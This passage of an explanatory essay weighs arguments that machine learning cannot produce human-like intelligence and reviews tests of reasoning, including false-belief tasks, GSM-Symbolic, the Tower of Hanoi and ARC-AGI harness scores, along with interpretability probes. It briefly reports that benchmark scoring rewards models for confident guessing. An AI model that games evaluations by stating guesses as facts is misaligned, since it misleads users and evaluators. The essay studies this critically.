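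Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like in casual tests but fails careful ones. They apply this conclusion to language, perception and reasoning individually, as well as to whole minds. Their argument covers any method of building AI, so if it were correct, no form of machine learning could produce a human-like mind in practice.

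### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues treat 𝒟 as a source of human behaviour when they describe Dr Ingenia's task, but when they apply her method to the puzzle, they let 𝒟 be any source from which a computer can draw examples quickly. A method that learns human behaviour very well might still fail on strings that look encrypted. It then couldn't be used to solve the puzzle, and there would be no contradiction.

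Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of images, though a neural network learned to do this in 2012. They would also "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn from every source of examples. Computer scientists had known roughly that since the 1980s.

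Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can exploit this structure if it favours the right sort of pattern from the start, a preference that researchers call its inductive bias. The network that learned ImageNet searched for the same small patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere.

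Every learner needs some bias of this kind. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answer, 0 or 1, for three of four possible inputs and has to guess the fourth. If all ways of assigning the answers are equally likely, the fourth is as likely to be 0 as 1, so no way of guessing is better than any other. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that nothing can be a general learner without some assumption about the range of tasks. That is correct, but it applies equally to people. A machine with human-level intelligence would only have to learn well in the world we live in.

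Guerzhoy argues that the proof still allows countless data sources that resemble nothing people do, including streams of ungrammatical nonsense, even though it requires that a computer be able to draw examples from the source quickly. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" mathematically and then showing that human behaviour itself contains the kind of data on which learning systems fail.

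People can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so perhaps their behaviour does include such data. But learning may become easy if the data contain the written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, failing to predict the result isn't a failure of intelligence.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, our existence would be an almost impossibly lucky accident, unless the standard hard problems in computer science have a fast solution. Computer scientists assume that they don't, but nobody has proved it. The argument is suggestive, though evolution had billions of years and did not work by copying examples of human behaviour. A child is a closer comparison, because children do learn from a limited number of examples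 of what people do. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a child starts with a human brain. A brain does provide a very good inductive bias, but they have not proved that engineers could never supply one that is good enough.

None of this shows that machines can learn to be as intelligent as people, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. His critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless repeated the claim of intractability in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They are mainly concerned there with psychologists who use AI models as shortcuts to a theory of the mind, and van Rooij told Radboud University that researchers can't treat AI "as if it's a cheat code". She may well be right even though the proof fails, because a very capable machine could still work quite differently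 from a person.

### What if the future is unlike the past?

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the fact that a system learns from the past but has to act in the future. They say that people and societies are "non-ergodic". Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one long run is the same as the average over many separate runs. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a gambler's money by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5 per cent a round. If each gambler starts with £100, the typical gambler has about 50p after 100 rounds, while a few enormous winners raise the expected average to about £13,000.

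A learning system that makes few errors on test cases it has never seen will probably make similarly few on later cases, provided they come from the same source. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human life, because it constantly produces new kinds of case. They conclude that no learned model can have general intelligence. They accept that the mind is physical, but think nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of it. They add that simulating a brain directly would require knowing the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles.

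But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that learning will fail. People have no guarantee that the future will resemble the past either, and they cope because much of what they have learned continues to hold. A non-ergodic process can still be learnable. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds of the bet can work out its rule, which holds in every later round, even though no one can predict a particular gambler's fortune.

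Landgrebe and Smith warn that the bet is much simpler than real complex systems. That is fair, but their argument then needs the further premise that human life has too few stable patterns for a machine to learn from. They give reasons to expect new situations but don't prove that earlier learning is useless in them. It is also unclear why an intelligent machine would have to model a whole human being. To replace a doctor, a machine would have to diagnose illnesses well, which it could do without predicting what any particular doctor would think.

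### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl objects more specifically that a system can't discover causes just by fitting patterns in data. He distinguishes three levels of question. The first is association, where we ask what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as whether a storm is likely when the barometer falls. The second is intervention, where we ask what would happen if we did something, such as whether pushing the barometer's needle down would bring a storm (it wouldn't). The third is counterfactuals, where we ask what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a ship lost in the storm would have survived if it had stayed in port.

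Answers at one level generally don't settle questions at the next. Suppose a lamp and an alarm always turn on and off together, and are on half the time. The lamp might be triggering the alarm, or a hidden timer might be controlling both. The records would look the same however long we kept them. But if we switched the lamp on by hand at random moments, the alarm would be on every time if the lamp triggers it, and only half the time if a timer controls both.

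Even experiments don't settle every counterfactual. Suppose half of the patients given a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and keep ill everyone who would have recovered. The trial's results would be the same either way, but only in the second case did the drug cause the treated patients' recoveries.

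These examples prove Pearl's mathematical point, which applies to any system that only observes and has no prior assumptions about what causes what. It doesn't limit all machine learning, because a system that learns by acting can switch the lamp on and see what happens. Language models are a less obvious case. They only read during their first stage of training, but that text includes reports of experiments, causal explanations and arguments about what might have happened. Pearl made this point in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*. As Guerzhoy notes, Pearl's argument gives no reason to think that a network couldn't represent causes, so the question is whether it can learn them.

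In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt asked what a system must have learned if it already acts well. Their agent makes a decision in an environment that someone alters, perhaps by making a disease more common or a medical test less reliable. They proved that if the agent chooses nearly as well as possible across a wide enough range of alterations, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices. The observer does this by varying the alterations gradually and noting where the agent switches actions. The proof assumes that the agent's decision affects its reward but not the parts of the environment that determine the reward.

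Richens and colleagues removed that restriction in *General agents contain world models* (2025), which deals with agents that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose pushing a stuck door opens it 70 per cent of the time. An observer asks the agent to choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes, opening the door more than *k* times or opening it *k* times or fewer. A competent agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switch to the other goal when *k* reaches about 70. The observer can use the switching point to estimate the probability that a push will open the door, without looking inside the agent. The longer the goals an agent can reliably achieve, the more accurate the model an observer can recover. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals, and it assumes that the agent can see the whole state of an environment whose rules never change.

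Neither theorem contradicts Pearl, and the 2024 one supports his view that acting well in changing conditions requires causal knowledge. Nor does either show that training will produce such an agent. But they do rule out one way of explaining success away. If a system really met these conditions, a sceptic could no longer say that it had learned nothing but associations. (Whether existing networks contain models of this kind is a question for experiments, some of which have found them in simple cases.)

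### LeCun's compounding errors

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that the way language models write makes them unreliable over long stretches. A model produces one token, adds it to the text and goes on from there. If each step has a probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, and nothing can undo a mistake, the chance that all *n* steps are right is:

$$(1-e)^n$$

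If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, its chance of making no errors is 37 per cent over 100 steps and about 0.004 per cent over 1,000. LeCun concludes that models of this kind can't be made reliable without fundamentally changing how they work.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on whether mistakes are permanent. If the model, or another program that checks its work, repairs 95 per cent of them, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.05 per cent, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 per cent to about 61 per cent. Such a high repair rate is more plausible for computer code, which often fails visibly when it's wrong, than for a historical essay with a false date.

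The formula doesn't set a maximum task length either. The chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/*e* steps, which is 69 steps when *e* is 1 per cent and nearly 1,400 when it is 0.05 per cent. Each time developers halve the rate of lasting errors, they double the length of task that a model can complete half of the time. How far they can reduce that rate is an empirical question, and models now complete much longer tasks than they used to.

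It also matters whether errors are independent. A model could make no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten but go wrong at 10 per cent of the steps on the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 1 per cent per step, but it would complete about 90 per cent of tasks with 1,000 steps. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, because some tasks are harder than others. Clustering can also do harm, because a model reads its own earlier words as it writes, and one mistake it doesn't notice can lead to several more.

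It is also unclear what counts as a "step." Most sentences can continue in several acceptable ways, so an unusual word needn't spoil an answer. When people do a long calculation by hand, the chance of a mistake also grows with each step, and they get through it by checking their work.

LeCun is a method sceptic who still supports machine learning. He wants to train networks on video and other sensory data to predict an abstract representation of what will happen next, rather than every pixel or word. A planning system would then use those predictions to compare possible actions. If his system worked, it would refute the claim that no learning system can be intelligent.

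### Can false statements be eliminated?

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no model can avoid them entirely. They used a technique called diagonalisation. Suppose we make one list of all the models in some family and another of all the questions. We then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model in the family is now wrong about at least one question.

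The argument does not depend on learning, so it applies equally to programs that people write by hand, and to people if a computer could in principle reproduce their answers. It has much the same limitation as the intractability proof, because the mathematician chooses the "correct" answers in order to defeat the models. Xu and colleagues did not show that a model must be wrong about any particular question that people care about. Making mistakes also does not rule out intelligence, since everyone makes them.

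Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang gave a more realistic account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They considered facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. They expect a model to give false answers to at least about 20 per cent of questions about birthdays after its first stage of training if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. This is because when many facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that don't appear at all. Their result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the real frequencies, which training on text tends to bring about.

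Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can answer "I don't know". A program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers would never state a falsehood if it gave that response to everything else. They think hallucination persists partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model then scores best by guessing, even when its guess has only a 10 per cent chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when that chance was above 75 per cent. Different scoring wouldn't supply the missing birthdays, so a model that made fewer false statements would also have to leave more questions unanswered.

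### Systems that stop learning

The weights of most language models stay fixed after release, so conversations with users don't change them, whereas people usually get much better at a new job over their first year. Some critics conclude that such models can't do everything people do, and that AGI will need a new method.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system can't learn how to keep learning just by imitating people. Spending a year mastering a new field changes a person's brain. To imitate that person for the whole year, a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effects of those changes using only the text it reads and writes.

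The usual reply is that a model can learn quite a lot this way. It can read a manual a user gives it, follow a few worked examples and keep notes for later. But notes can't replace every kind of learning. For example, a person who has forgotten how to play the violin won't get far by reading even a good description of how to do it.

Developers can also keep adjusting the weights after release. They already do this between versions, and stopping at release is a choice about how to run a product. There are serious practical obstacles, however. Training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, and networks often need far more examples than people do. If a new colleague needs ten demonstrations of a task and a machine needs a hundred times as many, someone will have to demonstrate it 1,000 times. By Chollet's standard of efficient learning, this would count heavily against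 the machine.

Nobody has proved that learning systems can't overcome these obstacles, and a system that did so by continuing to adjust its weights would still be machine learning. So the objection supports scepticism about a method, or about present systems, but not about machine learning as a whole. It is also weaker against calling a system intelligent than against calling it AGI. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He would have been unable to do most jobs, but he could still hold a conversation and solve crosswords, and the psychologists who studied him for decades did not doubt that he was intelligent.

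## Do these systems reason, or repeat what they have seen?

Nobody has proved what learning systems can or can't do, so researchers have to test them. But a language model's training data may contain the test questions or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. When a model answers a published question correctly, it may have worked out the answer, or it may have memorized that question or one very like it.

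In this debate, reasoning usually means reaching an answer by steps that would also work on other problems of the same kind. Recall works only for what a system has already seen. To tell the two apart, researchers change the details or rules of a known problem, write new problems and keep them unpublished, or build a test in which every task needs a different idea.

### Tracking what other people believe

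Researchers have tried several of these methods on the false-belief task, a test from child psychology. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. Somebody else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Keller and Eisenmann review how language models have done on such tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did about as well as people on a collection of established tasks. But psychologists had been publishing tasks like these since the 1980s, so the model's training data probably included many of them.

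Michal Kosinski therefore asked an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis to write forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children. Another team wrote a new set of tests, on which GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. Because the tasks and tests were new, remembered wording could not explain all of GPT-4's success.

Tomer Ullman then changed the stories. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, passed the original task but answered the new version as if the person would still believe the label. Ullman concluded that such models probably don't track beliefs at all. However, another team found that many of the errors on his altered tasks disappeared when the story spelled out what followed from the change, for example that the person could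 see the popcorn. This suggests that some of the errors came from missing what the change implied, rather than from failing to track beliefs.

### New numbers and new rules

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the first method to arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 questions from a well-known set of school word problems, turned each one into a template, and filled in new names and numbers 50 times, which gave them 5,000 questions. A small Google model, Gemma 2, fell from 87 per cent on the original questions to an average of 79 per cent on the new ones. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored about 95 per cent on both. A model that had only memorised the originals would have done far worse than either. (A score of 87 per cent on 100 questions also has a standard error of about 3 points, so smaller drops could easily be chance.)

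Accuracy fell further in their other experiment, which added to the questions a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. The drop was as large as 65 points, and about 17 for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

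Nearly every number in a school word problem is needed for the answer, so a model can learn to use them all, even when some are irrelevant. Children learn this too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 young pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an age. We might conclude that those children weren't reasoning when they answered, but not that they could never reason.

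In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested models on eleven familiar tasks with changed rules. One task was addition in base nine, where we carry at nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 47, we add 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 3 plus 4 plus 1 is 8, so the answer is 83, compared with 82 in base ten. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit sums in base ten but made many more mistakes in base nine. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the model had understood the changed rule. Across the eleven tasks, models generally did better than guessing but clearly worse than under the usual rules. These results are hard to explain if the models only recited answers or if they had learned addition in a fully general way.

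Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter puzzles, such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" Most people say *ijl*. Lewis and Mitchell then printed an alphabet in a scrambled order and asked for answers that followed the new order. People still did well, but the models did much worse. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models failed because the scrambled puzzles require counting along a list, which those models did badly, and that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when it was allowed to write and run code.

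Sceptics outside universities have devised tests on the same principle. In *Can Machines Think Redux*, Twilight Patriot describes asking models to list the Super Bowls in which the winning score was a prime number. The models could list the scores and the primes separately but couldn't combine them. He attributed this to how rarely the two subjects appear together in the training data. Eleven months later, newer models usually succeeded by writing a short program. He did not count this as thinking, since a person with the list wouldn't need a program. That is a fair distinction, but his original explanation was that a pattern-matcher could not consider both subjects at once, and a program that picks out prime winning scores has to deal with both.

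Another check is to test models on new problems from outside the laboratory. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year for the world's best school students, and Keller and Eisenmann report that language models reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The models had certainly trained on past problems, as the students had, but nobody had published solutions to the new ones beforehand.

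### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple led by Parshin Shojaee published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that language models don't reason. The researchers tested models that write out long chains of reasoning, using puzzles they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of discs on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

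To move *n* discs, we first move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disc, then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If *T*(*n*) is the number of moves, then *T*(1) is 1 and

$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Shojaee's team asked the models to write out every move. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models coped with small towers but got sharply worse beyond about eight discs, where they broke the rules or repeated earlier positions. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although one might have expected more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues got the same result when they later supplied the algorithm for a less famous puzzle about jumping checkers, so they argued that the models have a general difficulty carrying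 out logical steps.

Critics first replied that the models had run out of tokens. If each written move takes about ten tokens, a fifteen-disc solution needs about 330,000, and Apple had set a limit of 64,000. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models did very well on fifteen discs when asked for a short program that prints the moves. This test was preliminary, and it is weak evidence of reasoning because the Tower of Hanoi program appears in many programming textbooks.

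The limit on length also can't explain failures at eight or ten discs, since even ten discs take 1,023 moves, or only about 10,000 tokens. Occasional mistakes might explain them, because errors compound, as in LeCun's argument. A model that gets 0.1 per cent of its moves wrong will complete eight discs 77 per cent of the time, ten discs 36 per cent and twelve discs about 2 per cent. Its accuracy on each move stays the same, but a graph of its completion rate looks like a collapse. A person would probably also struggle to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, though Apple's researchers did not test people.

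Some models make mistakes much more often than that. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that tried the puzzle with seven discs without extended reasoning. It made 22 correct moves, then put disc 5 on top of disc 3 and continued making illegal moves. Its output marked the puzzle as solved at move 63, the number of moves needed for six discs rather than the 127 needed for seven.

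The second reply concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat and some combinations of people are forbidden. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues answered that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. That is a good answer to the charge that the unsolvable puzzles produced the result. The failure at three pairs also fits the critics' other point, that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule gives each next move, whereas River Crossing requires a search among many possible moves.

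Later tests supported parts of each side's case. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but they still had trouble at around eight discs. On River Crossing, however, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), completed a tower of twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they gave a language model the strategy and the current position, and took a vote among several answers to catch mistakes. Because people had designed the procedure, the result doesn't show that the model can plan. It does show that the model could apply the rule but had lacked reliability over a long run.

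### A test designed to defeat memory

Chollet designed his grid puzzles, the first set of which is now called ARC-AGI-1, so that memorised answers would help little. In a simple puzzle, the rule might be that the largest blue shape turns red. The solver has to produce the whole new grid, cell by cell. The grids have up to 30 rows and columns and use ten colours. Even a ten-by-ten grid has 10<sup>100</sup> possible colourings, so blind guessing is hopeless. The tasks rely only on ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. The official test tasks are private. People take about 30 seconds per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

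Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20 per cent of the tasks, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Models trained only to predict text did badly, and the foundation says that even the versions available in March 2026 did badly.

Two changes raised scores in 2024. Contestants let their models keep adjusting their weights during the test, using the examples in each new task, and reached 53.5 per cent. OpenAI's o3, trained by reward to reason at length, then scored 75.7 per cent within the contest's cost limit and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. These results support a method sceptic who says that predicting text is not enough, but they count against anyone who says that no machine learning is enough, because both changes were further uses of machine learning.

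ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with tasks that combine several rules or require the solver to interpret symbols. The designers tested it on more than 400 people, who took about five minutes a task, and kept only tasks that people could solve. The best contest score in 2025 was 24 per cent, at a cost of 20 cents a task (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had passed 85 per cent and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had reached 91.25 per cent. Her system had no internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

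By then the foundation doubted that its puzzles were still new to the leading models. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC files use those numbers for the two colours, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained the code, so the model had evidently learned the format in training. It need not have seen the private answers. A developer could ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the ones that worked. A new puzzle would then always be close to something the model had practised. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not.

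ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

To keep the games novel, the designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also ran up to a million random moves to check that a player couldn't beat any level after the first by luck.

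Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with people, and thinking time doesn't count. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. The foundation says that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that each person can solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the published play logs that the average human tester would score about 48 per cent on the public games.

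No leading AI system reached 1 per cent at launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation studied 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1 per cent.

### One model, two scores

A language model can't play a game by itself. It needs a harness, which is software that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and determines what it can still read from earlier turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of its models' poor performance to the official harness. After every move, this harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes, dropping the oldest part when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old material, as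 it does in its own products. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newer model on a set of unpublished games. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's scores as 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on one that used OpenAI's own system for managing what the model remembers. Faisal gives newer scores for three other models, and the table includes those with a result on both harnesses.

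| Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, OpenAI's test) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best standard score in December belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 81.2 per cent.

These differences first affect how we measure progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the official leaderboard. Sol used the standard harness, so its score should be compared with the 62.7 per cent Astra scored on that harness. That is still an eightfold increase within a few months.

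ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that every company's model faces the same conditions, and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI replies that the standard harness removes something its models normally have. ARC Prize is measuring how well a model copes with only its own notes, while OpenAI is measuring how well it plays with its usual memory. Henry Molaison, who couldn't form new lasting memories, would probably have played these games badly if he'd had to start afresh after every move, but that wouldn't have told us much about his reasoning within a single move.

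Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that Astra's top score depended on proprietary software that rivals can't use. This is a reason not to use the score to rank companies. The software would also cast doubt on the model's reasoning if it contained strategies for the games, but ARC Prize describes only ways it preserves and condenses the model's own work.

Scores are quite different when the software around a model has strategies built in. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had hand-crafted this software, called a harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. Scores on the public games also need to be read with caution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom system called Tycho that scored 100 per cent on them in July 2026,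 but its builders could study those games beforehand.

With OpenAI's memory system, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once it had worked out a game's rules, it generally needed no more actions than people do, although ARC Prize had expected that an AI which solved a game would still need much more exploration than a person. It kept notes on positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it had made up. In a separate test, where it could write code, it built a model of a maze with moving guards, and also a tool to compare the model's predictions with what happened on the screen.

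This comes close to the efficient learning on unfamiliar tasks that Chollet asked for. However, the score counts only actions in the game, not the enormous amount of practice a model gets in training, which may have included similar games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

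A model can also get the right answer by using a rule the test's designers didn't intend. Suppose that in every example of the ARC puzzle above, the largest shape is also the leftmost. A solver that turns the leftmost shape red will seem to understand the puzzle, but it will fail on a grid where the largest shape is on the right.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger and colleagues in Mitchell's group gave models and people simple ARC-style puzzles and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did and captured the intended idea less often. When the models received pictures instead, their accuracy dropped sharply, but many of their stated rules were correct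 and they applied them badly. Accuracy alone would therefore overstate the models' abstract reasoning on text and understate it on pictures. One weakness of the method is that a model's stated rule may not be the one it used.

Mitchell argues in an interview with Quanta Magazine that AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists also can't assume that their subjects understand.

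Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found a related problem in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 per cent of the definitions were correct. But even when the models had defined a concept correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example of it more than a quarter of the time. Guessing would be wrong half the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

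Exams work for people because a student who misunderstands a concept usually gets some of the questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams don't work for models if models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. People also sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it, and the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. But it would be odd for a person who can explain a rhyme scheme to choose a word they can hear doesn't rhyme. So we can't assume that a correct definition from a model shows the understanding it would show in a person.

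Stored answers can't explain the models' successes either. A system that only retrieved what it had read would fail on newly written stories and unpublished Olympiad problems, and it would have nothing to retrieve in a game whose rules it had to discover. But training may give a model many procedures, each of which works on a family of similar problems and fails outside it. The mistakes in base nine and with the kiwis fit this explanation well. Astra's results fit it only if one family includes games that people designed to be unlike each other, and a procedure that general is hard to distinguish from reasoning.

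## What is happening inside a trained model?

Two models can give the same answers on every test researchers have tried, even if one follows a general procedure and the other combines many narrow ones. Block used the example of a machine that looks up whole conversations to argue that intelligence depends on the process behind the answers. If he is right, researchers have to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour to tell whether it is intelligent.

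Engineers can record every number a model computes while producing an answer, but they have difficulty telling what the numbers do. Keller and Eisenmann explain why using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. Engineers understand a language model's machinery down to the logic gates, but the procedure came from training, so they have to discover it.

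### Reading a network and changing it

Each layer of a neural network passes a long list of numbers, its activity, to the next. To find out whether the activity contains some fact, researchers record the activity for many inputs for which they know the fact. They then train a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to predict the fact from the activity alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the probe predicts the fact correctly for new inputs, the activity contains the information.

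Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose a network doubles whole numbers. One of its internal numbers stores the input, and another is 1 when the input is odd and 0 when it is even, but no later layer uses the second one. A probe would detect oddness perfectly, although oddness plays no part in the doubling. A powerful probe might also calculate something that the network never calculated.

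The second tool, intervention, avoids both problems. Researchers change the activity partway through a calculation and let the network finish. In the doubling network, changing the oddness number doesn't affect the output, while changing the stored input from 4 to 5 changes the output from 8 to 10. Ten is the correct output for an input of 5, which is good evidence that the network uses the stored number to represent its input. Making the output wrong would be much weaker evidence, because damage almost anywhere in the network can do that. An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may keep a second copy of the information.

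### A board that nobody described

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both tools on a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, each game written as a list of squares. They didn't give it the rules or indicate that the squares formed a board.

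On games it hadn't seen, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 times. To check whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained the network again without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still an illegal move only about twice in 10,000 times.

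Nobody had shown the network a board, but *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the moves and the rules determine a single position at each point in a game. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, but a more flexible probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on a network with random weights, so its accuracy on the trained network must have depended partly on what that network had learned.

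Li and colleagues then changed the network's activity so that the probe showed a different state for one square, and checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. Changing one disc can change which moves are legal. If a row has an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order, Black can play on the empty square and trap the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to trap in that row. With the intervention, the network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed, compared with 2.68 without it. The intervention worked just as well on positions that no legal game could reach, which would not appear in a list of past games.

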